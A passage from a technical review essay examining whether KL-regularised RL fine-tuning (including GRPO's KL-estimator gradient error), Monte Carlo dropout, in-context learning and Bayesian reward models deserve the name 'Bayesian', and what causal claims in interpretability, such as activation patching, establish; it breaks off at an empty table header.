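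The second assumption is that training uses this exact penalty, with the arguments in this order. The third is that training reaches the optimum. Until it does, the policy π is not the posterior, but the last formula for J shows that any increase in J reduces KL(π ‖ π*) proportionally. In the example, J is 0.1 before training and 0.247 at the optimum. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, so nobody knows how far a run is from the optimum.

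### The case against calling it reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian description is better than the usual one, mainly because of distribution collapse. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average reward with no penalty. Its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, so the second answer in the example gets 100%. Better rewards or a more thorough search wouldn't prevent this, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution. They argue that nobody would want a language model that produces only one response, even if that response were the best. They also cite experiments in translation, summarisation and code generation in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied.

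In reinforcement learning terms, the KL penalty looks ad hoc. It can be written as part of the reward, r(x) + β × ln(ref(x)/π(x)), but this reward changes whenever the policy does, and reinforcement learning theory gives no reason to choose it. In the Bayesian account, the penalty follows from the choice of target distribution.

Their other argument borrows the term "double dissociation" from neuropsychology, where it means that each of two abilities can fail while the other survives. Reinforcement learning without a divergence to minimise leads to degenerate text, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. For instance, generative distributional control minimises KL(target ‖ policy) and gets comparable results. They conclude that the divergence seems to account for the success. Their evidence comes from different papers and tasks, without an ablation that changes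 one component and holds the rest fixed.

They claim the Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. If a model behaves badly, either the target was wrong or training failed to approximate it well. The same target can also be reached without training. In the example, one can sample answers from the reference policy, always keep the second answer, and keep the first only 13.5% of the time. The second answer then makes up 45% of the kept samples, but 78% of all samples are discarded.

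The argument about collapse has held up less well. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalised optimum can itself put nearly all its probability on a single answer. The probability ratio of two responses under π* is their ratio under the reference policy multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). With β = 0.001, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. If two responses earn the same reward, their ratio does not change for any β, so a correct solution that the reference policy rarely writes remains rare compared with a common one.

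*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to prove the opposite, that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero. Both results are correct, because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to help diversity. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a popular training library, and at that value the first answer in the example keeps a probability of about one in 8 billion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees with Korbak and colleagues that the pressure to collapse comes from the average-reward term, but describes the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

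Still, GX-Chen and colleagues found the problem by following Korbak and colleagues' advice to write down the target and examine it. Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, until the target gives all good answers equal probability. It made the outputs of language models and molecule-design models more diverse without lowering their quality. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also defines a target first and then chooses a divergence for approaching it. This approach needs a target distribution, but not the words "prior" and "posterior". GX-Chen and colleagues call it distribution matching, a term that *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) also uses for the general framework.

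### Does the code optimise this objective?

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so algorithms estimate it from samples. Let w be ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled answer y. A blog post by the researcher John Schulman popularised three estimates, which most papers now call K1, K2 and K3:

- K1 = −ln w, the plain estimate
- K2 = ½ × (ln w)², the squared estimate
- K3 = w − 1 − ln w, the low-variance estimate

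K1 averages to exactly KL(π ‖ ref) when the samples come from π. K3 does too, because w averages 1, and it usually varies less than K1 and is never negative. K2 does not average to KL(π ‖ ref).

GRPO adds K3 to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and lets the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show why this goes wrong. The average of an estimate K depends on the policy in two ways, through the formula for K and through which answers the policy samples. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

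gradient of the average of K = average of (gradient of K) + average of (K × gradient of ln π(y)).

Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and computes only the first part. For K1, this part is the average gradient of ln π(y), which is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so the penalty only adds noise. For K3, it is the gradient of KL(ref ‖ π), which has the arguments swapped. For K2, it is the gradient of KL(π ‖ ref), which is correct even though K2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

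Suppose training on the two-answer question has brought the policy to a 50% probability for each answer, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the second answer. The reward pushes this parameter up with a gradient of 0.25, and the penalty pushes it down with β times the gradient of the KL divergence.

| Penalty in the loss | Average value | Average gradient | Net push at 50% | Final share of second answer |
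|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(π ‖ ref) | 0.511 | 0.549 | −0.025 | 45% |
| K1, plain | 0.511 | 0 | +0.250 | 100% |
| K2, squared | 0.734 | 0.549 | −0.025 | 45% |
| K3, low-variance | 0.511 | 0.400 | +0.050 | 59% |

At this point the intended objective would lower the share of the second answer, while GRPO's penalty lets it rise to 59%. Tang and Munos give the formula for the swapped optimum, β × ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ (about 1.085 in the example) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

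The swap does not simply weaken the penalty. At β = 0.04, the intended optimum gives almost no probability to the first answer, while the swapped one still gives it 3.6%. Tang and Munos call the effect of K3 "incidental" because it comes entirely from the term w − 1, an optional correction that reduces noise. Doubling that term would double the effective penalty without changing the average of the estimate.

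The swapped optimum is also not a posterior with exp(r/β) as its likelihood. In Bayesian inference, evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on the prior. The intended optimum always multiplies the odds of the second answer by 7.39, but the swapped optimum multiplies them by 12.7 when the reference policy gives that answer 10%, and by 4.2 when it gives it 50%. The Bayesian description is therefore false for GRPO as published, even if training runs to convergence.

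Vojnovic and Yun derived the swap four months before Tang and Munos. They wrote that it was "unclear whether this was the intended design", whereas Tang and Munos call it a bug. Vojnovic and Yun also studied the effect of dividing each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does. With groups of two, this division leaves the example at 59%, but with very large groups it raises the figure to 84%.

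These papers are hard to compare because they use "reverse KL" in opposite senses. Tang and Munos, like Vojnovic and Yun, use it for KL(reference ‖ policy). Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, use it for KL(policy ‖ reference), as does *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026). "GRPO penalises the reverse KL" therefore describes a bug under the first convention and the intended design under the second.

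One correction is the older PPO recipe, which subtracts K1 from the reward and leaves it out of the loss. This is correct because PPO multiplies rewards by the gradient of ln π(y), which supplies the second part of the formula, and the first part is zero for K1. The Bayesian reading therefore fits the methods that Korbak and colleagues had in mind better than it fits GRPO, which came later. Another correction is to put K2 in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2.

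Vojnovic and Yun suggested multiplying K3 by PPO's probability ratio. The ratio is 1 at the start of a round, but its gradient isn't zero, and it adds the missing 0.149 to K3's 0.400 in the example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the company that introduced GRPO, adopts this correction. According to the report, it matters most for tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference policy. Other projects had already copied the original loss by the time the report came out.

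### A further error for sequences

Most code computes a penalty for each token of a response and adds them up. On average, this sum equals the KL divergence of the whole response. But differentiating each penalty separately ignores how an early token affects later tokens.

Suppose the policy begins with A or B, each with probability 0.5, like the reference policy. After A, it continues as the reference policy would. After B, its next-token distribution has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference policy's. The divergence of the whole response is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the policy could reduce it by choosing A more often. The correct gradient with respect to the log-odds of B is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. But the penalty at the first token has a gradient of zero because the two policies agree there, so the per-token loss does not lower the probability of B.

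This error remains even with K2. Weighting each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response fixes it. Using K3 in the loss combines the two errors. At each token the gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ policy), but the preceding text comes from the policy. The swapped divergence for whole responses would require text from the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't even part of the gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

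### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos first tested the formulas on artificial problems with 100 possible answers, where they could compute the exact optimum. They used random rewards, drew four samples per update by default and repeated each experiment 100 times. When the only goal was to reduce the divergence, differentiating K1 increased it because the noise moved the policy at random. Differentiating K3 reduced the divergence, though more slowly than the correct gradient. With a reward added, the correct gradient moved the policy towards π*, and drawing more samples brought it closer. Differentiating K3 instead moved the policy to the swapped optimum, as predicted.

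Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With β = 0.001, K3 and the correct gradient produced about the same reward at the same distance from the reference policy. The penalty did have an effect, since with K1 in the loss the policy moved further from the reference to reach the same reward. They suspect that the order of the arguments in the KL divergence hardly mattered because the policy stayed close to the reference. The two-answer example supports this explanation. If the reference policy gives (0.9, 0.1) and the policy has moved only to (0.88, 0.12), the two divergences are 0.0021 and 0.0020. If it has moved to (0.5, 0.5), they are 0.51 and 0.37.

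The error mattered far more in distillation, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone. The two models' output distributions start far apart. Training with K3 did little to reduce the divergence, whereas the correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily. Accounting for later tokens reduced it faster, and lowering the noise helped further.

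Shah and colleagues compared four arrangements, with K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss. Only K1 in the reward has the correct gradient for whole responses, provided the samples come from the current policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

K1 in the loss should behave like no penalty, but the noise it adds made three of the four Llama runs and some of the Qwen runs unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. They attribute this to high bias and variance. The bias can do harm when, for example, a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference policy to 0.01. K1 is then −2.3, which acts as a bonus and pulls the probability back up, whereas K3 is +6.7, a penalty that pushes it down further.

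Training was stable with K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, but the results were worse than with K1 in the reward, which is the correct arrangement. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology, relative to its scores with K3 in the loss. The gains for Llama were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences.

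This doesn't necessarily contradict the Llama result of Tang and Munos, because the comparisons differ. Tang and Munos compared runs at equal distances from the reference policy, while Shah and colleagues compared final scores at equal values of β. The two penalties have different optima at the same β, and in these experiments a larger β lowered the scores, so some of the advantage may come from an effectively weaker penalty. The comparison also changes two things, because K1 in the reward accounts for later tokens and K3 in the loss doesn't. Testing K2 in the loss would have separated the two errors, but the study leaves it out. Shah and colleagues found that KL(reference ‖ policy) stayed lower with K3 in the loss and that the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, stayed lower with K1 in the reward. They say that neither finding directly explains the gap in performance.

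Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, report a larger difference for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training with K1 collapsed, training with K3 stagnated and training with K2 reached the highest reward. They explain K3's failure numerically. They apply the estimate to a whole response at once, so w becomes enormous or tiny, and K3 includes w itself while K2 uses only its logarithm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the order of the arguments.

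Large training runs often generate responses with a policy that is several updates old, in which case none of the four arrangements has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using responses that were up to 20 updates old. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stayed stable. A penalty can apparently stabilize training even when its gradient doesn't match any posterior. In their code-reasoning experiment, which used fresh responses, training without a KL penalty gave the best results.

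## Do dropout uncertainty and in-context learning deserve the name "Bayesian"?

The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty describes the distribution that training aims for. Other papers call a model Bayesian because of how it handles uncertainty. Calling a method Bayesian in this sense implies that it has a prior and a likelihood, that its posterior follows from them by Bayes' rule, and that its uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as data arrive.

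Estimating the bias of a coin illustrates these commitments. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior. The likelihood of heads is the bias, and the likelihood of tails is one minus the bias. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip lands heads. With 5 heads and 5 tails, the estimated bias is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14. With 500 of each, the estimate is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.016. The order of the flips doesn't affect these results, because the posterior depends only on the counts.

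### Monte Carlo dropout

Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. In their method, Monte Carlo dropout, the same input passes through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. The average output is the prediction, and the spread of the outputs, plus a constant for noise in the data, is the uncertainty. The method works on any network already trained with dropout and needs only the extra passes.

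The Bayesian justification for dropout starts with a Gaussian prior over the network's weights and a likelihood corresponding to the training loss. Variational inference is then used to find the distribution q, from a simpler family, with the smallest KL(q ‖ posterior). Each member of this family is one set of weights with units switched off at random. Minimising the divergence then means minimising the average error with units randomly switched off, plus KL(q ‖ prior). The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which developers often use anyway. Estimating the first term with one random pattern of switched-off units per training example gives ordinary dropout training.

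Gal and Ghahramani conclude that a dropout network is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" to a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of a standard Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. It is easy to read too much into this equivalence, because it doesn't establish how good the approximation is.

In the usual recipe, the developer picks the dropout rate by hand, and that rate largely determines the spread of the predictions. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows this effect with a network that only estimates an average. Suppose the network has ten units with the same weight θ, and each stays on with probability 0.5. The prediction is θ times the number of units that stay on. That number averages 5, and its square averages 27.5. If the measurements average 5.5, the weight with the smallest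 expected squared error is 5.5 × 5 / 27.5 = 1. The predictions then average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.58.

The network gives these same figures after ten measurements and after ten million. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian estimate has a spread of about 0.32 after ten measurements and 0.0003 after ten million. Dropout can also greatly understate the uncertainty. If the only measurement is 0, the best weight is 0, so dropout gives a spread of 0 after a single measurement.

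The calculation leaves out the penalty on squared weights. Restoring it doesn't help, because the variational argument itself makes the penalty fade as the data grow. Osband and colleagues also prove that, for any network with a fixed rate and penalty, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They consider a program that chooses between two slot machines by drawing one sample from its uncertainty and acting as if the sample were true. With dropout as the source of uncertainty, it goes on choosing the worse machine at a rate that never falls to zero. (Their paper also corrects a slip in the derivation that Osband had published in 2016, though the message stays the same.)

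*Concrete Dropout* answers this objection by tuning the dropout rate from the data along with the weights. In the example above, raising the probability of staying on towards 1 would shrink the spread towards zero. The paper derives its tuning rule from the Bayesian interpretation, so here researchers used the theory to decide what to change. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning improves the approximation, but point out that it guarantees nothing about the remaining error or how fast that error shrinks.

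The variational argument also has a gap, which Ghahramani helped to find. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out that KL(q ‖ posterior) is undefined for dropout, because q puts all its probability on isolated points and a posterior from a Gaussian prior gives every single point a probability of zero. Earlier repairs blurred the points slightly or rounded the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues prove that both repairs lead to the same objective after subtracting a constant that grows without limit. The gradients of this objective match those of dropout training, so the algorithm does not change. They leave open whether minimising this "quasi-KL" gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

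Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested MC dropout on problems whose exact posterior has a formula. In one, the fitted model has ten weights and the data come from a model of the same form. Dropout switches each weight on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, none of which is the true model. Dropout therefore assigns the true model zero probability, and KL(exact posterior ‖ dropout) is infinite. For the Gaussian approximations they tried, the same divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2.

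The zero probability counts less against dropout than it seems to, because an approximation made of 1,024 samples from the exact posterior would almost certainly also give the true model zero probability. The more serious problem is that a single set of ten fitted weights fixes all 1,024 of dropout's points, since each point is that set with some weights replaced by zero. The data therefore can't move the points independently to show which weights are uncertain. Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest a reading in which dropout has a different prior, with an on-off switch for each weight. Even under that reading, dropout samples the switches from the prior and never updates them.

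### How dropout behaves where data are missing

A useful uncertainty estimate should grow where the model has seen no data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, dropout can't do this between two clusters of data. If dropout isn't applied to the inputs, its variance is a convex function of the input, so between any two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. Exact inference has no such limit. In a test with two clusters, near-exact methods gave a markedly larger variance in the middle, while dropout's variance was as small there as next to the data. Deeper networks can in principle produce any pattern of variance, but training doesn't necessarily find the right one.

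Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, studied this in a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They sampled 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, leaving a gap in the middle from −0.5 to 0.5, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network, which has a prior over its weights and samples from the posterior by slow simulation.

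The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the edges of the data, but dropout's stayed about equally wide everywhere. The same happened in two dimensions, where the team gave the Gaussian process 500 points and the dropout network 10,000 so that both fitted the training data about equally well. Inside a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors, but its uncertainty did not increase. Its fit also depended on the random start. Over 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156.

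Most of this comparison rests on plots, and the dropout and Bayesian networks used different activation functions, which could explain some of the difference. Foong and colleagues saw the same contrast when they used the same activation function for both kinds of shallow network, so the mismatch is probably not the main cause. Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. They got a more Bayesian-looking pattern by combining networks from several random starts, and the match was closer when they trained those networks without dropout.

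Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed rate therefore has a stated prior and likelihood, but it is only loosely connected to the posterior and its uncertainty doesn't shrink properly with more data, so "approximate Bayesian inference" is too generous a name. The name was still useful. Hron and colleagues give two reasons to reinterpret a method, to explain its behaviour and to extend it, and judge that the Bayesian account of dropout has arguably helped to extend it.

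### In-context learning and the martingale test

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Under the Bayesian hypothesis, pre-training gives the model an implicit prior over tasks. The examples are evidence about which task the prompt contains, and the model's prediction is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes a strong version of this claim in its title.

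The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian needs a further assumption to be testable, because the chain rule makes any language model's predictions conditional probabilities. That assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples doesn't matter. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions for an infinite exchangeable sequence can always be written with a prior and a likelihood.

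*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. It requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average when the model adds its own imagined data to the prompt. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the Bayesian coin formula gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 0.667. The prediction rises to 9/13 if the next, imagined flip is heads and falls to 8/13 if it is tails. The average is 0.667 × 9/13 + 0.333 × 8/13, which is again 0.667. A model that moved to 0.75 after imagined heads and 0.65 after imagined tails would average 0.717, so it would have become more confident in heads without seeing a new flip.

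A model can pass the test without being Bayesian about coins. Suppose a model's next prediction is always 90% of its previous prediction plus 10% of the latest flip, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. This model has the martingale property, but it gives recent flips more weight than old ones, and its predictions for a real coin keep fluctuating however many flips it sees.

Falck and colleagues showed 50 coin flips to models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and had each model continue the sequence many times. They then compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model. The coins had a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the reference's 95% intervals, although GPT-4 fell outside them for two of the three coins. Over 100 generated flips, models fell outside the intervals more often. When the data were 100 numbers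 from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task in words about patients with a symptom and a disease.

They also measured how quickly uncertainty shrank as the prompt grew. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian reference, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the reference.

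These results rule out the exact claim for the models tested, but the longer runs are weaker evidence against an approximate one. As Falck and colleagues note, a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per flip, 22% of the 25-flip continuations and 63% of the 100-flip ones would go wrong. For this reason, they removed outliers and concentrated on short continuations. They used only small, synthetic datasets, which let them know the right answer.

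### Bayesian on average?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and measure how much they worsen predictions. Their measure is extra log loss, the standard penalty for giving a low probability to what happens next. If the Bayesian prediction is b and the model predicts q, the average extra loss is KL(b ‖ q). This is the sum of the error of the model's average prediction over all orders of the examples and the additional loss from using only one order.

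Suppose the right probability of heads is 0.5, and the model predicts 0.6 for one order of the earlier flips and 0.4 for another. The average of the two predictions is right, so the first part is zero. Using a single order adds 0.029 bits per flip to the loss, which is 1 bit even when the model predicts the right probability. A difference of 20 percentage points between two orders of the same data is therefore small by this measure, though any test of exchangeability would detect it.

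Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions. With 256 flips in the prompt, they then measured an extra loss of 0.020 bits for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for one twice that size. But they acknowledge that predicting the observed frequency of heads does equally well with so many flips. Short prompts are more informative. With four flips, the smaller model's order-averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency by 0.134 bits. Even this result supports only a modest conclusion, because adding one to each count before dividing reproduces the Bayesian formula for a coin.

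Order sensitivity was also partly useful. When the team renumbered the examples' positions so that their place in the prompt mattered less, variation between orders fell about 21-fold, but log loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636.

"Bayesian in expectation" is an accurate name for a model's average prediction over different orders of the examples, but users normally enter the examples once and get the prediction for one order. Chlon and colleagues say their results don't show that language models contain literal posteriors.

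The hypothesis is more likely to hold when developers choose the prior themselves. Prior-fitted networks train on artificial datasets drawn from an explicit prior, with the Bayesian prediction as the target. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports that their average uncertainty falls slightly over the first few imagined data points, which violates the martingale property, and then stabilises.

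In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) reach a more negative result for models trained to choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. In theory, such a model samples from a Bayesian posterior if it is expressive enough and trains on unlimited data. The trained models gave different action probabilities for histories that contained the same evidence, and the variants that could simulate future rewards also failed the martingale test. Designing the models to ignore the order of the evidence didn't remove the violations. Yet the models' decisions often earned almost as much as those of a true posterior sampler. The tests check whether the average difference is zero, so with a large enough sample they will detect even a difference that hardly affects any decision.

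The martingale property is also useful without any claim that a model is Bayesian. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to measure how far language models entrench their first opinion while reasoning. For a Bayesian reasoner, the slope of the change in belief against the starting belief is zero. If a model that starts at 70% tends to end at 80%, and one that starts at 30% tends to end at 20%, the slope is 0.5.

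### Bayesian reward models

A reward model with an accurate measure of its uncertainty could help reduce reward overoptimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which is sometimes the one it overrates most. Suppose one response scores 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another scores 5.4 with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives 4.5 and 3.4, so the first response now ranks higher.

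*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) estimates uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. It trains a small set of add-on weights while the rest of the network stays frozen, finds their most probable values given the prior and the preference data, and fits a Gaussian centered on those values, using the curvature of the log-probability. This method has a prior, a likelihood and an approximate posterior derived from both.

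The Laplace approximation's uncertainty also shrinks with data. In the simplest case, the only unknown is the difference in reward between two answers, with a standard normal prior, and people's choices split evenly. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the curvature and the prior adds 1, so the standard deviation is 1/√26, or 0.20, after 100 comparisons and 1/√101, or 0.10, after 400. The uncertainty from dropout with a fixed rate doesn't shrink this way. "Approximately Bayesian" is a fair name for the Laplace approximation, although it covers only the add-on weights and a single peak of the posterior, and it can't show that the preference data are misleading.

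*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as the unknown, with a prior over it and a rule for updating that prior from a few demonstrations in the prompt. The posterior is conjugate, meaning that it belongs to the same family as the prior, as in the coin example, where updating only requires adding to the counts. Because the model reads the demonstrations in context, whether it updates properly needs the same checks as in-context learning, such as shuffling the demonstrations and adding informative ones to see whether the uncertainty falls.

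### When an unfaithful approximation is still useful

An approximation doesn't have to match the exact posterior to be worth using. Foong and colleagues allow that an unreasonable prior and poor inference might together produce practical uncertainty estimates that have little to do with the exact posterior. Gal and Ghahramani reported that dropout gave better predictions and log-likelihoods than earlier methods, which counts in its favour whether or not one accepts their derivation.

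Dropout has a worse record on tasks that depend on knowing where data are missing. In a case study where a model chose which data to collect next, Foong and colleagues found that exact inference can bring considerable benefits, which disappeared with dropout. Osband and colleagues tuned dropout for a series of exploration problems and still couldn't get it to work on the larger ones.

A good average score is therefore weak support for the defence. The support would be stronger if 95% intervals contained about 95% of outcomes, both for inputs near the training data and for inputs far from it. The method should also beat a small ensemble of ordinary networks with the same compute. For a reward model, the relevant ablation is to shuffle the uncertainty penalties among the responses. If people rate the chosen responses just as highly afterwards, the posterior did not improve the choice.

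## What do papers claim when they call a finding or a reward model "causal"?

Calling a result "causal" implies that changing one thing changes another, not just that the two occur together. Alignment researchers use the word in two main ways. In interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, they use it to claim that part of a model produces a behaviour. In reward modelling, they use it to claim that the reward model scores answers by what makes them good and ignores features that merely accompany good answers.

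### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a language model that refuses harmful requests. An associational question asks whether certain activations, the numbers a network computes internally, predict refusal. An interventional question asks whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question asks whether the model, having complied with a particular prompt, would have refused that prompt if the activations had been different.

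Suppose one internal unit is on for half of all prompts, and the model refuses 90% of those prompts and 10% of the rest. The unit may cause the refusals, or an earlier part of the network may detect words about weapons, switch the unit on and separately cause the refusals. Both explanations fit the data, but a researcher can tell them apart by forcing the unit on for every prompt. The overall refusal rate will rise from 50% to 90% if the unit alone controls refusal, and stay at 50% if the unit only accompanies it.

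A causal effect is identified when the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. The original refusal rates don't identify the unit's effect without an identification assumption, such as that nothing earlier in the network influences both the unit and refusal. Economists often have to defend assumptions like this because they cannot run the experiment.

Average effects are not enough to answer the counterfactual question. Suppose the model picks its words partly at random and, for one prompt, switching the unit on raises the chance of refusal from 20% to 60%. In 100 runs, 80 would comply with the unit off and 60 would refuse with it on, so between 40 and 60 of the 80 must change from compliance to refusal. If the model complied in a run with the unit off, the chance that it would have refused with the unit on is therefore between 50% and 75%.

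Joshi and colleagues conclude that counterfactual claims require a model of what stays fixed, and that ordinary interventions don't provide one. This seems too strict for raw activations. A researcher who saved the random numbers from the original run can rerun the same prompt with only one unit changed and see how the output would have differed. Counterfactual claims about a concept such as harmfulness are harder to support, because nobody knows which activations to change and which to hold fixed so that only the concept changes. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when interventions on a language model coincide with counterfactual reasoning.

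### What replacing an activation shows

The standard intervention in interpretability is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. If copying one set of activations from the clean run into the noisy run raised the probability to 0.5, it would recover 54% of the lost probability.

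This is a real experiment because the researcher decides which activations to replace and leaves everything else alone, so no hidden common cause can explain the change. Joshi and colleagues call the measured quantity "genuinely interventional". "Causal" is an exact term for the effect of this replacement on this network with these inputs, and the researcher needs none of the economist's assumptions about hidden influences to use it. The result is still an average over the tests the researcher chose to run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the population of interventions behind each reported score.

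*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim, crediting patching with "definitive causal claims" and "rigorous causal proof". But a successful patch doesn't show that the component is the only one that can produce the behaviour. Suppose a model answers "Seattle" if component A or component B is active, and both are active in the clean run and inactive in the noisy one. Copying either component's clean activation into the noisy run restores the answer.

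In the opposite direction, copying A's noisy activation into the clean run changes nothing, because B still works. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats such a null result as evidence that the component is not on a causal path to the output, which would be wrong here. If the model needs both components, disabling either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Testing in both directions therefore reveals more than testing in one.

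*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists further risks of patching. A copied activation may not fit its new context and may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. The effect may also hold only for a narrow set of prompts. The book recommends combining patching with other interventions, using unrelated patches as controls, and testing on prompts that weren't used to find the component.

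Patching a component also does not show that it represents a named concept. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations by comparing honest answers with dishonest ones, and the honest answers are also more formal. Changing the pattern changes the answers, but the pattern may track formality rather than honesty.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how many explanations can pass the usual tests. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to examine every subnetwork. Many subnetworks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single subnetwork could have several consistent interpretations. They also tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly under interventions.

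The result shows that an explanation can pass the causal tests without being unique, though language models may leave more or less room for rival explanations than these toy networks do. Méloux and colleagues add that uniqueness may not matter to somebody who only wants to predict or control the model. It does matter for a claim such as "this is the circuit for refusal".

### How often do papers state their assumptions?

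Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for such assumptions in published work. They deliberately selected ten papers to cover four lines of research:

- circuit discovery, which looks for the subnetwork behind a task
- sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once
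- causal abstraction, which tests whether a simpler algorithm responds to interventions as the network does
- probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from activations

The ten were a mix of pioneering and newer papers from several conferences and Anthropic's online research series. One person coded them on four questions. Two people then coded 30 papers for a larger audit, which covered the same lines of research and a wider range of venues. Neither saw the other's codes or the earlier ones.

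| Question | Result for the 10 papers | Agreement on the 30 | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
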